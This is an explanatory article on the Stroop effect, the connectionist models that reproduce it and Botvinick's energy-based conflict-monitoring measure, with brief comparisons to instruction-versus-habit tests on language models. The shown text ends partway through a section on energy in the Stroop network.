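# Stroop and conflict-monitoring models as precedents for conflict inside a single neural network

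## What is the Stroop effect, and what is being asked of language models?

The Stroop effect is a delay in naming the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. People take longer to say "blue" when they see the word "red" in blue ink than when they see a plain blue patch, because the word interferes. The American psychologist J. Ridley Stroop measured the delay in college students in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935). Psychologists have used versions of his task ever since to study how people follow an instruction when a strong habit favours a different response.

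Since 1990, psychologists have also built small neural networks that show the same delay. About a decade after the first ones, they added a component that measures the clash between responses and strengthens control when the clash is large. Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Training gives such a model strong tendencies, and when a prompt calls for something else, the tendency sometimes prevails. Whether the older work justifies saying that the model was "in conflict" depends on what the word means and on how these networks arrive at an answer.

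### The human findings

In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a colour word and ignores the word's meaning. The word names the ink colour on congruent trials ("red" in red ink) and a different colour on incongruent trials. Experimenters compare both kinds of trial with a control, such as a row of coloured Xs, which doesn't spell a word.

*On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) collected the standard response times. Reading a colour word takes about 350–450 milliseconds, and naming a colour patch or a row of coloured Xs takes 550–650. A conflicting word usually adds about 100 milliseconds to colour naming, a delay called interference. A matching word saves roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds, which psychologists call facilitation. When the task is to read the word, the ink colour makes almost no difference to the response time.

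Stroop's own figures for colour naming were larger. A hundred students took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 solid squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words, an increase of 74 percent, or nearly half a second per item. This exceeds the later figure of 100 milliseconds probably partly because the students worked through whole sheets and had to correct their mistakes as they went. When reading the words instead, seventy students took only 2.3 seconds longer for 100 words in conflicting ink than for the same words in black, a difference that Stroop judged unreliable.

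The students usually gave the right colour in the end. On the incongruent sheets, 59 percent left some errors uncorrected, an average of 2.6 in 200 responses. The word slowed their answers far more often than it made them wrong.

Stroop attributed the delay to the "habit of calling words". Literate adults have read words countless times but have rarely had a reason to name the colour of the ink. Reading is therefore the prepotent response, the one that training or habit has made strongest for a stimulus, whatever the current instruction. The instruction to name the ink is new and has no such history behind it. This difference is why the task became the standard case. LibreTexts' *Top-down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, a textbook chapter, presents it as perhaps the most studied test of executive function, roughly the ability to hold behaviour to a chosen goal. People with damage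 to the prefrontal cortex (PFC) have particular trouble with incongruent colour naming. In AI research, *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also treats the task as the canonical way to study how a system suppresses a prepotent response.

Reading does not seem to interfere with colour naming simply because it is faster. If the word interfered only because it reached the point of response first, giving the colour a head start should reverse the effect. M. O. Glaser and W. R. Glaser tested this in a 1982 experiment, which Cohen and colleagues discuss. They showed the colour as much as 400 milliseconds before the word, and it still did not interfere with reading.

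Practice seems to matter more. In a 1988 study that Cohen and colleagues also describe, Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call arbitrary shapes by colour names, so that one shape might be "green". After a day of training, a conflicting ink colour interfered strongly with naming the shapes, while the shapes had no effect on naming the ink colour. Colour naming, which is weaker than reading, was stronger than shape naming. After 5 days, the shapes interfered somewhat with colour naming. After 20 days, they interfered strongly, and conflicting ink no longer interfered with naming the shapes. So a response is prepotent only relative to another response, and a few weeks of training can change which of the two is prepotent.

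In language models, an override here means that the model gives the prepotent response instead of the instructed one. The older literature uses a similar term for the reverse. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001), "response override" means that a person overcomes the prepotent response and follows the instruction.

### A parallel in a language model

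A prompt can also conflict with a language model's habitual responses. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built a Stroop-like test of this conflict. The prompt supplies a glossary in which "doctor" means "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor" under that glossary. The instructed answer is "forest", but the prepotent answer is "hospital", because ordinary text associates that word with doctors. The control replaces "doctor" in both the glossary and the request with a word that has no strong associations in this context, such as "class", and keeps the same two candidate answers.

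In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, "forest" is about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" when the glossary defines "class", and about 3,000 times as probable when it defines "doctor". The familiar association between "doctor" and "hospital" cuts the lead by a factor of roughly 6,000, but in this example it falls well short of making "hospital" the more probable answer. Wang calls the analogy with Stroop methodological, meaning that it lies in the matched control and requires no assumptions about perception.

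Instructions can also override habit. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to treat one word as if it were another, and then had it complete sentences. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the instructed word from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18 to 2 percent. Other researchers have given language models a text version of the Stroop task itself, and *CogBattery* (2026) compares the results with those of humans.

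Incongruent trials affect people mainly by slowing their responses. A language model goes through the same number of processing steps for each word it produces, however familiar or strange the instruction, so these tests measure how the conflict changes the probabilities of the answers.

### Units, weights and layers

An artificial neural network consists of units, simple elements that each hold a number called an activation. Connections pass activation from one unit to another. Every connection has a weight, which sets how strongly the sending unit affects the receiving one and in which direction: a positive weight excites and a negative weight inhibits. A unit adds up what it receives, each activation (a) multiplied by its weight (w), together with a constant of its own, the bias (b):

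net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

In the early Stroop models the logistic function then turns the net input into the unit's activation:

activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−net input))

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and a net input of zero gives 0.5. The Stroop models depend on the curve's shape, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Raising the net input from 0 to 1 lifts the activation from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from −4 to −3 lifts the activation only from about 0.02 to 0.05. A unit with a strongly negative bias therefore barely responds to its input until something else offsets the bias. The 1990 model uses this property to represent attention.

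The weights come mostly from training. In backpropagation, the standard method, the network receives an input and produces an output, and the training program compares that output with the desired one. The program then passes information about the error back through the network and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network produces roughly the desired outputs. If one kind of example appears ten times as often as another, the connections used for it tend to grow stronger, much like a habit.

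Current language models also learn by backpropagation, but from enormous amounts of text and with a different architecture, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) introduce in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard design for large language models. The model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the layers change the list by addition. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream.

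Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head brings in information from the current and earlier positions, so that what the glossary contains can affect the position where the answer is due. A feed-forward block works on one position alone. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

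P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. All the probabilities are greater than zero and together they make 1. One sweep from the input tokens to this list of probabilities is a forward pass.

Under the formula, only differences between logits affect the probabilities. In the "doctor" prompt, Gemma gives "forest" a logit 8 higher than that of "hospital". If both words are single tokens, "forest" is therefore exp(8), or about 3,000, times as probable.

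### One distribution or two processes?

If a trained response overrides an instruction and the model outputs "hospital", were two processes in conflict, or did one network just compute one distribution in which "hospital" ranked first?

The softmax is a reason to prefer the plainer description. A forward pass uses one set of weights to compute a single list of probabilities from one prompt. Nothing in the list shows which part of the probability comes from habit and which from instruction. A split in the probabilities also doesn't have to mean a conflict. After "they sat down on the", a model may divide much of its probability between "sofa" and "couch", which mean the same thing.

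But the network builds this list in steps. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final state of the residual stream as the sum of the starting numbers and whatever each attention and feed-forward block has added. Apart from a rescaling step that many models apply at the end, each logit is then also a sum, so we can calculate how much each block contributed to "forest" and how much to "hospital". If some blocks raise "forest" because of the glossary while others raise "hospital" because of what "doctor" normally means, it would be accurate to speak of two processes within the single computation. The 1990 model is also one network with one set of response units, but its designers built in its two pathways, whereas researchers have to find any such pathways in a transformer.

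The two descriptions can therefore both be true. The word "conflict" can be used to make at least three claims of different strengths, and much depends on which one is meant.

The weakest is interference, in which one source of input makes the correct response slower, weaker or less likely. In Cohen and colleagues' framework, this happens when two pathways share a set of units and produce dissimilar patterns of activation there. Researchers can establish interference without looking inside the system, by comparing a conflicting input with a well-matched control. The 100-millisecond slowdown and the reduced lead of "forest" are both examples. Such a comparison doesn't show what happened inside, since an input could weaken the correct response without activating a competing one.

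Co-activation means that two incompatible responses are active at the same time inside the same network. Botvinick and colleagues define conflict this way, as "the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations". In their models, responses are incompatible when their units inhibit each other. It is less obvious what would make two answers incompatible in a language model's residual stream. Output probabilities cannot establish co-activation, because the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability after any prompt, including both "hospital" and "forest". Evidence for co-activation has to come from the activations before the softmax.

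Monitored conflict is a stricter condition still, because the system itself must detect the co-activation and use it to adjust its control. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that people do this, and that a region of the medial frontal lobe, the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), responds when conflict occurs. Their motive was partly theoretical, since earlier accounts explained what control does but not how it comes into play, which left it as a little man in the head who "just knows" when to step in. A monitor within the system would fill that gap. Computing the amount of conflict from a network's recorded activations does not show that the network uses that quantity. For that, some signal within the network has to track the conflict and change the processing that follows. A network can show interference on every incongruent trial without such a signal, as the 1990 model does.

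## How does a single network produce Stroop interference?

Cohen and colleagues showed in 1990 that a network of twelve units is enough to produce Stroop interference. In their network, reading and colour naming work in the same way and end at the same response units. They differ only in that the network gets far more training on words, which makes its reading connections stronger. An instruction to name the ink makes the reading pathway much less responsive but doesn't shut it off, so some of the word's signal still gets through and slows the answer.

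### Two pathways and an instruction

The network has two input units for red and green ink, and two more for the words "red" and "green". The colour inputs connect to one pair of intermediate units, and the word inputs connect to a separate pair. Both pairs connect to the same two response units, one for saying "red" and one for saying "green". A pathway is a chain of connected units from input to response, and pathway strength is how strongly its trained connections drive the response.

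Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink. The colour pathway excites the "red" response and inhibits the "green" one, while the word pathway does the opposite. Interference occurs at the response units because the pathways meet there. In this framework, two tasks that shared no units would not interfere with each other.

The last two units are the task-demand units, one for "name the colour" and one for "read the word". Every intermediate unit has a bias of −4, which holds it on the flat part of the logistic curve, where a small change in input changes its output about a fourteenth as much as it would at zero. When a task-demand unit is on, it sends +4 to both intermediate units of its pathway, which cancels the bias and moves them to the steepest part of the curve. The intermediate units of the other pathway stay at −4.

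The task-demand unit sends the same amount of activation to both intermediate units in a pathway, so it carries no information about whether the answer is "red" or "green". It affects only how strongly the pathway responds to its own input. The model therefore needs no special mechanism for attention, which is just another source of activation arriving through ordinary connections. But Cohen and colleagues set the strength of those connections by hand, and they didn't try to explain how a person turns a spoken instruction into an active task-demand unit. An instruction can only select between two tasks the network has already learned.

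### From activation to response time

Stroop experiments mostly measure time, while an ordinary feed-forward network produces its answer in a single sweep. To make the network take time, Cohen and colleagues averaged each unit's net input over successive cycles of processing. They borrowed this idea from an earlier model by McClelland:

average(t) = τ × net input(t) + (1 − τ) × average(t − 1)

activation(t) = logistic(average(t))

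The constant τ, which is 0.1 in these simulations, controls how quickly a unit responds to changes in its input. If the net input to a unit jumps from 0 to 2.20 and stays there, then after one cycle the running average of that input is 0.22 and the unit's activation is 0.55. The activation reaches 0.81 after ten cycles and 0.89 after thirty, then slowly approaches 0.90.

That final value is the logistic function of 2.20, which the unit would have reached at once without averaging. The same is true of every unit in the network, because processing is feed-forward, with activation passing only from the inputs to the responses. The averaging therefore affects only how quickly the network approaches its final state. If τ is 1, there is no averaging and the model runs in an ordinary single pass, like a transformer.

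A separate mechanism decides when to respond. Each response has an evidence accumulator, a running total that starts at zero. On every cycle the accumulator gains a random amount, whose mean is

μ = 0.1 × (activation of this response − activation of the strongest other response)

The first accumulator to reach 1.0 determines the response, and the number of cycles it took is the response time. The units receive random noise, so response times vary from trial to trial, with a long tail of slow responses like that in human data.

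The model's response times are counted in cycles, so Cohen and colleagues fitted a straight line for each experiment to convert cycles into milliseconds. In the basic simulation, each cycle equaled 12 milliseconds, and they added a constant 206 milliseconds for the parts of the task that the model leaves out, such as early vision and speaking. They also adjusted the strength of attention from one experiment to the next. The model's close match to the absolute human times is therefore weak evidence for it, and the pattern of times across conditions is a better test.

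Other researchers have rebuilt the network, but they had to correct the published description. In *Effects of Damage to the CDM Stroop Model*, Wiles, Chenery and colleagues set the standard deviation of the accumulator noise to 0.01 because the 0.1 in the 1990 paper was an error. The 1990 paper also describes giving the network unlimited time to settle after the task-demand unit comes on, but they found that this produced too little interference. Twelve cycles of preparation gave the best match. The amount of interference therefore depends partly on how long the network prepares before the stimulus arrives.

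### What the network learns

Cohen and colleagues trained the network on only four examples: red ink, green ink, the word "red" and the word "green", each on its own with the appropriate task-demand unit on. The network never received ink and a word together, whether or not they matched. Cohen and colleagues reasoned that people rarely meet such stimuli in ordinary life. Interference appears the first time both pathways receive input at once, so the network did not learn to produce it.

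Each word example appeared in every round of training, while each colour example had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any given round. The connections from the inputs to the intermediate units started at useful values of 2 or −2, on the assumption that people can tell colours and word forms apart before they learn to name them. By the end of training, these weights had grown to 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colours. The connections to the response units started near zero and reached about 2.5 for words and 1.3 for colours, according to Wiles and colleagues' diagram.

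Ten times as much practice made the last connections only about twice as strong. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, so the changes shrink as performance improves. Human practice has similarly diminishing returns. Response times usually fall along a power law,

response time = a + b × N^(−c)

where N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time that practice can reach, b is the room for improvement at the start and c is the rate of learning. After 100,000 rounds of training on colour naming alone, the network's mean response time followed such a curve closely, with c at 0.67. The spread of its response times also shrank along a power law, with a c of 0.74. In a 1988 study, the psychologist Gordon Logan had found that the two rates are the same in people, at least for some tasks.

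When the network also had to learn the input connections from scratch, it first went through a long slow phase and no longer followed a power law. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the law may hold only for learning simple mappings between things that a person can already distinguish.

Nobody has measured how much more practice people have at reading colour words than at naming colours, so the ratio of ten to one is a modelling choice. Ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave comparable results with other settings adjusted to compensate. Consistency may also matter, as well as frequency. A string of letters nearly always goes with the same word, whereas the colour red also goes with heat, embarrassment and "stop". Consistent pairing would strengthen a pathway in the model too.

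### A worked example

Take the intermediate units first. When a word is present but the task is to name the colour, the word's intermediate unit receives 2.63 from its input and −4 from its bias:

2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which gives an activation of 0.20

When a colour is present but the task is to read, the colour's intermediate unit receives

2.20 − 4 = −1.80, which gives an activation of 0.14

When the colour-naming unit is on, it cancels the bias, and the same colour unit receives a net input of 2.20, which gives it an activation of 0.90. Attention strongly affects both pathways, but more signal still gets through from an unattended word than from an unattended colour. The last set of connections widens this gap because the word pathway's weights are larger there too.

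Suppose the task is to name the ink of the word "green" printed in red. In the colour pathway, the intermediate unit for red is at 0.90 and the one for green is at 0.10. Together they excite the "red" response by 1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 1.04. The word's intermediate unit, at 0.20, reduces this input by 2.5 × 0.20, or 0.50. This leaves 0.54, about half of what the response would receive from the ink alone.

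When the task is to read the word, the attended word pathway contributes 2.16 to the correct response, and the conflicting ink subtracts only 0.18. The ink's interference is about a third as strong as the word's was in color naming, and it opposes a signal twice as large.

The following table extends the calculation to the accumulators. It uses the rounded weights and omits noise and the time activation takes to build up, so the cycle counts are lower than in the full simulation.

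| Task | Stimulus | Net input to correct response | Activation of correct response | Cycles to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour naming | Control | 1.04 | 0.74 | 20.9 |
| Colour naming | Incongruent | 0.54 | 0.63 | 38.1 |
| Colour naming | Congruent | 1.54 | 0.82 | 15.4 |
| Word reading | Control | 2.16 | 0.90 | 12.6 |
| Word reading | Incongruent | 1.98 | 0.88 | 13.2 |
| Word reading | Congruent | 2.35 | 0.91 | 12.1 |

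The network reproduces the main human findings. Reading is faster than colour naming. A conflicting word slows colour naming by about 17 cycles, while a conflicting ink colour slows reading by less than one. A matching word speeds colour naming by only about 5 cycles, so interference is much larger than facilitation.

A conflicting word slows the response more than a matching word speeds it up, even though both change the net input by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues trace this asymmetry mainly to the logistic curve, which flattens as activation approaches 1. Subtracting 0.50 from the net input lowers the activation of the correct response by 0.11, while adding 0.50 raises it by only 0.085. The accumulators then enlarge the difference, because the waiting time is the threshold divided by the rate, so a drop in the rate adds more time than an equal rise removes.

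Earlier researchers had proposed separate mechanisms for interference and facilitation, partly because of this asymmetry. In the model, a single mechanism produces both. The logistic function was included so that the network could compute more than a linear one can and so that attention could change how responsive the units are. Because the asymmetry was not built in, it supports the model better than it would if it depended on a fitted setting.

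### Can the word win?

In all of these cases the network gives the right answer, and the word slows colour naming without overriding it. People do sometimes say the word instead of the colour, and the model has trouble reproducing these errors. Wiles and colleagues tried to simulate people with very mild Alzheimer's disease, who make many fast errors of this kind. They slowed the network and weakened its weights and biases, which brought its response times close to the patients' on control and congruent trials. Its times on incongruent trials were consistently too long, and it made hardly any errors.

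The researchers attribute this to the accumulators. With two responses, one accumulator loses, on average, as much evidence as the other gains. A word that only slows the correct response therefore gives the wrong response no chance to reach the threshold first. Counting very slow trials as errors would have produced the right curve, but for the wrong reason.

Still, under the model's equations, the word can override a weak instruction. In another simulation, Cohen and colleagues lowered the activation of the task-demand units step by step. Both tasks slowed, colour naming more than reading, and colour naming needed a more active task-demand unit when a word competed with it than when none did. In the worked example, when the colour-naming unit is only about a third active, the colour pathway's contribution falls to 0.50, the same as that of the conflicting word. Below that level of activation,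 "green" becomes the stronger response.

The model treats slowing, where the right answer comes late, and override, where the answer is wrong, as two degrees of the same competition. Which one occurs depends on the strength of both pathways and on how active the instruction is.

### Why an early colour doesn't interfere with reading

Glaser and Glaser showed the colour 400 milliseconds before the word, which should have more than made up for the colour's disadvantage of about 200 milliseconds, but the colour still didn't affect reading. Cohen and colleagues wrote in a 1988 technical report that colour naming seems to be weaker than reading, not just slower.

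In their model, "weaker" means that activation levels off at a lower value. Without attention, the intermediate unit for a colour climbs to 0.14 and stays there, however long the colour is displayed, because this ceiling depends only on the weights, the bias and the input. The ceiling was lower still for this experiment, in which the colour and the word appeared in separate places. Interference is smaller in that arrangement, so the modellers changed the bias from −4 to −4.9, which lowers the colour's ceiling to about 0.06.

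The simulation didn't fully match the human times. When the colour came well before the word, it slightly affected reading in the model but not in the Glasers' subjects, although Neumann has reported a small effect under some conditions. The mismatch is more serious when the word appears more than 200 milliseconds before the colour. Such a word hardly disturbs people, perhaps because they get used to it, but it interferes more in the model, which has no process that would make the effect of a continuing input fade. Pathway strength therefore explains why a head start doesn't reverse the Stroop effect, but not how interference changes over the whole range of intervals.

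### How practice reverses the effect

If interference depends on strength, and strength comes from training, then enough practice at a weak task should make it interfere with the task that used to be stronger. MacLeod and Dunbar found this in people who practised naming shapes for 576 trials a day. After the first day, naming a shape took more than 100 milliseconds longer than naming a colour. After 20 days it was slightly faster, and shapes now interfered with naming colours instead of the other way round.

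To simulate this, Cohen and colleagues took the network that had already learned words and colours and added a third, untrained pathway for shapes. They gave it as many exposures to each stimulus as the subjects had received: 72 before the first test, 504 before the second and 2,520 before the third. The network showed the same reversal. At the start, the colour pathway dominated the shape pathway, just as the word pathway dominated the colour pathway in the standard task. The colour pathway could take on this opposite role without any change in its own connections, because its role depends on its strength relative to the competing pathway.

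Early in practice, the new direct pathway alone was much slower than people. Cohen and colleagues therefore added a second, indirect route for shape naming, with an extra set of units and ready-made connections. It represented the slow, deliberate means by which people perform an unfamiliar task, such as remembering that "orange" is the shape that looks like Florida. The model then fitted the learning curve closely, and the network relied more on the direct pathway as that pathway grew stronger. The modellers used the indirect route as a stand-in and did not claim that it explains how people follow a new instruction.

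The model also failed to match people's performance after 5 days of practice, when the two tasks were about equally strong. In people, each task interfered substantially with the other. In the model, they interfered only a little, whatever settings the modellers tried. The modellers also checked whether the human result could come from averaging trials on which the shape interfered with trials on which the colour did. If so, the average interference would have been smaller than the one-sided interference at the beginning and end of practice, but it was about the same size. They called the result a general challenge to models of interference. The claim about relative strength works well for unequal tasks but less well for evenly matched ones.

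### Automatic and controlled processes

Psychologists had usually explained the Stroop effect by dividing mental processes into automatic ones, which are fast, involuntary and need no attention, and controlled ones, which are slower, voluntary and need attention. On this view, reading is automatic and colour naming is controlled. Under a standard test, if one process was faster than another and interfered with it, but the second did not interfere with the first, psychologists classed the first as automatic and the second as controlled.

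The shape experiment shows that the test gives contradictory results. Colour naming counts as controlled when compared with reading but as automatic when compared with shape naming after a day's practice, even though the colour-naming task and the history of practice behind it are the same in both comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that two processes of the same kind, differing only in strength, can look as if one were automatic and the other controlled. The two pathways in their network are otherwise alike, with the same sort of units, learning rule and task-demand unit, and the usual signs of automaticity appear gradually as the weights grow. Since such a network is sufficient to produce the Stroop pattern, the pattern alone can't prove that two different kinds of process are at work. The model doesn't prove, however, that human reading and colour naming are alike in every other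 way.

In the model, attention can also control a strong habit such as word reading. If attention had no effect on the word pathway, the stronger pathway would always determine the answer and nobody could name the ink colour of a conflicting word. A 1981 experiment on people by Kahneman and Henik, which Cohen and colleagues describe in their technical report, supports this. Subjects saw two colour words together, one inside a circle and one inside a square, and named the ink colour of the word in one of the shapes. Only the word in the shape they attended to interfered, although both words were familiar and in plain view.

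They still allow for controlled processing. When a task is so new that no direct pathway exists for it, they assume that people rely on indirect routes, which are slow, flexible and easily disrupted. But they deny that a task must rely on controlled processing merely because it is slow and another task interferes with it.

### How many responses?

Words interfere more when they name one of the possible answers, an effect that a network with only two colours leaves out. If green ink occurs in the experiment but blue ink never does, the word "blue" interferes less than the word "green". Cohen and colleagues simulated a similar result from a picture-naming experiment by Dunbar, in which people named drawings of five animals while ignoring printed animal names. They enlarged the network to ten words and ten pictures and gave the responses that were never correct a small negative bias (−0.1) to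 represent slightly less attention to them.

People took 781 milliseconds to respond when the word named another of the five animals and 748 when it named an animal outside the set. The simulation gave 777 and 750. The bias was chosen to fit the data, so the close match shows mainly that the same attention mechanism can also operate on responses.

The model was explicit enough to test easily, as Roelofs (2003) observes, and several groups did so. The best-known exchange concerned the number of possible responses. In *Explorations of Cohen, Dunbar, and McClelland's (1990) Connectionist Model of Stroop Performance*, Kanne and colleagues (1998) compared the model with data from people responding to sets of two, three or four colours. As the set grew, people slowed down more in colour naming than in reading. The model showed the opposite pattern, and its colour naming even became faster. Kanne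 and colleagues concluded that the model generally failed to capture the overall differences in speed between the two tasks.

Part of the reason is that with only two responses, each intermediate unit excites one and inhibits the other. At rest these influences cancel, so both response units have an activation of 0.5, where the logistic curve is steepest. With four responses, each intermediate unit excites one and inhibits three, so the resting activations fall below 0.5 and the response units become less sensitive to input.

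Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998), in *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task*, replied that the critics had left out the theory's principle that attention puts all task-relevant units, including the response units, on the steepest part of the curve. They changed the critics' four-colour network by giving each relevant response a bias that brought its resting activation back to 0.5, strengthening attention to the task, and lowering the resting levels of units for unused colours.

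The model now named colours more slowly as the set of colours grew. Going from two colours to four added an average of 4.4 cycles to colour naming and 3.0 to reading, or roughly 55 and 38 milliseconds by the paper's conversion. Across all conditions and set sizes, the model's times accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's average response times. But compared with the human data, the increase for colour naming was still too small, the increase for reading was probably too large, and matching words helped too much.

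The reply shows that the theory can accommodate most of the result, which is a weaker achievement than predicting it. The added biases followed from a stated principle, but their values varied with the task and the number of colours, and the network did not compute them. Cohen, Usher and McClelland acknowledged that the remaining errors might or might not point to a fundamental fault. They suggested that a different balance of training might help, but gave the original ratio of word to colour training as 5:1, whereas the ratio in the 1990 paper is 10:1. They also granted that reading and colour naming probably differ in important ways, but maintained that relative strength is what matters for the Stroop effect.

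Their most important concession was that the feed-forward design can lose useful evidence when several possibilities are partly active, because each intermediate unit in the 1990 network directly inhibits the responses it doesn't support. They give the example of a smudged three-letter word whose first letter could be R or P, the second E or F and the third D or B. Only "red" fits all three positions. But if each candidate letter inhibits the words that lack it as much as it excites the words that contain it, the two candidates in each position cancel each other out and no word gains any support.

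The remedy is to let the letters only excite words and to let the words inhibit one another. Several words then receive some support, but "red" receives the most and suppresses the others. This requires recurrent connections, because the word units now affect one another's activity. The modellers had avoided recurrent connections in 1990, partly because the learning methods of the time were poorly suited to them. Cohen and Huston produced a simplified recurrent version of the Stroop network in 1994, and Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) note that Botvinick and colleagues used this version for their work on conflict. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) still presents the 1990 pathway-strength explanation among the computational accounts of the effect.

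## How is conflict defined and measured in these networks?

Botvinick and colleagues measure the conflict between two units that inhibit each other by multiplying the units' activations. The 1990 network has no such units, because its two responses are not connected to each other. Botvinick and colleagues instead used Cohen and Huston's recurrent version, in which the responses inhibit each other.

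### A network that settles

Cohen and Huston kept the ink, word, response and task-demand units but changed how they connect. Connections between layers now excite in both directions, so a response that is becoming active sends activation back to the ink or word unit that supports it, and the ink and word units send activation back to the task-demand units. Units within each layer inhibit one another. Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1992), in *A parallel distributed processing approach to automaticity*, had already listed two-way connections and inhibition within layers among their general principles of information processing and noted that the 1990 model lacked both. Two-way connections let attention and stimulus processing influence each other at the same time.

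Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, an online code reconstruction of the network, uses stronger weights from the word units to the responses (2.5) than from the colour units (1.5). The inhibitory weights within each layer are −2.

Mutual inhibition means that the network can't reach its final state in one update. Suppose the ink sends an input of 2 to the "red" response, while the word, weakened by the instruction to ignore it, sends 1 to "green". These inputs are invented for illustration, and the example leaves out feedback to earlier layers. With no stimulus, two response units with logistic activations and a mutual weight of −2 both rest at 0.34. When the stimulus arrives, the first update raises "red" to 0.79 and "green" to 0.58. Each now inhibits the other more strongly, so the second update lowers "red" to 0.70 and "green" to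 0.36. "Red" then rises again because "green" inhibits it less. After a few more updates, the pair settles at 0.78 and 0.36.

The actual network moves in much smaller steps. In the Princeton code, a unit's running average takes only 1 percent of its value from the current input. The network runs for 500 steps with the task-demand unit on before the stimulus arrives, then for another 1,000 steps after it arrives.

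### What a measure of conflict has to do

In *A computational model of anterior cingulate function in speeded response tasks*, Jones, Cho and colleagues (2002) attribute the incompatibility of two responses to limits set by the body or the task. For example, nobody can say "red" and "green" at the same time.

It is harder to decide how much conflict a given pair of activations represents. Around 1960, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed three requirements: conflict should increase when the competing responses become more active, increase when there are more of them, and be greatest when they are equally active.

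Berlyne's own measure was based on entropy, which information theory uses to measure uncertainty. If response i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one response is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Entropy alone fails the first requirement because it depends only on the responses' proportions, so two weak responses score as high as two strong ones. Berlyne solved this by multiplying entropy by the average activation of the competing responses.

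His measure is calculated from probabilities, but a network's activations are not probabilities. If two units have activations of 0.9 and 0, dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 1 and 0, so there is no conflict. The softmax function instead gives 0.71 and 0.29, with an entropy of 0.87 bits. Multiplying this by the average activation of 0.45 gives a conflict of 0.39, although only one unit is active. Botvinick and colleagues avoided entropy because converting activations to probabilities requires extra assumptions.

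They chose energy, a quantity that the physicist John Hopfield defined for recurrent networks in 1982. It uses only the activations and weights that the model already has. With each pair of units counted once,

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Counting each pair twice would double every value without changing how conditions compare. The minus sign makes the energy positive when the weight is inhibitory. The following table gives the energy for two units with a weight of −1, next to Berlyne's measure with each activation divided by the total.

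| Activation of unit 1 | Activation of unit 2 | Energy | Entropy × average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A single active unit produces no energy, however active it is. The second and third rows have the same total activation, but the even split has nearly three times the energy. Raising both units to 0.9 increases the energy further. Adding competitors also increases it. For example, three units at 0.5 form three pairs, with a total energy of 0.75. Energy meets Berlyne's requirements, although an even split gives the maximum only when total activation is fixed. Activations of 0.9 and 0.5 give an energy of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for two units at 0.5.

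Energy generally measures how well a network's active units fit together. It falls below zero when an excitatory connection links two active units, so it isn't a measure of conflict in every network. Botvinick and colleagues could use it for conflict because they measured it within a single layer, where all the connections are inhibitory.

The measure also depends on the layer chosen. They measured energy among the responses, but acknowledged that conflict at earlier stages, such as recognising the stimulus, might also affect the ACC. Hofmann, Tamm and colleagues (2016), in *Conflict monitoring engages the mediofrontal cortex during nonword processing*, applied the same measure to the word units of a reading model. They describe it as the product of two words' activations, summed over every pair of words.

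### A monitor that only reads

Botvinick and colleagues added a single conflict-monitoring unit to each of three published models, keeping the models' original settings. On every cycle, this unit's activation equals the energy in the layer it is connected to. They compared the unit's activation across conditions that had produced more or less ACC activity in brain studies.

In these first simulations, the monitoring unit sends nothing back to the network, so removing it would not change any response or response time. The simulations therefore measure co-activation but do not yet contain monitored conflict. Botvinick and colleagues connected the unit to the source of control only in a second set of simulations.

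The models and the formula were fixed in advance, so Botvinick and colleagues could not adjust them to make the energy match the brain data. But they acknowledge that their choice of models was not neutral, because all three share the conflict theory's assumption that many processes run in parallel and influence one another. They left open how the brain would measure conflict.

#### The Stroop task

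The first simulation used Cohen and Huston's network. The colour-naming unit came on first, while inhibition kept the response units from activating early. Then the stimulus appeared and the inhibition stopped.

Energy rose quickly on every kind of trial, because both responses moved up to resting levels above zero. It then rose higher on incongruent trials than on congruent or neutral ones. The two-response example shows why. As before, the ink contributes 2 and the word 1, and the inhibitory weight is −2.

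| Stimulus | Input to "red" | Input to "green" | "Red" settles at | "Green" settles at | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Red ink alone | 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| "Red" in red ink | 3 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| "Green" in red ink | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

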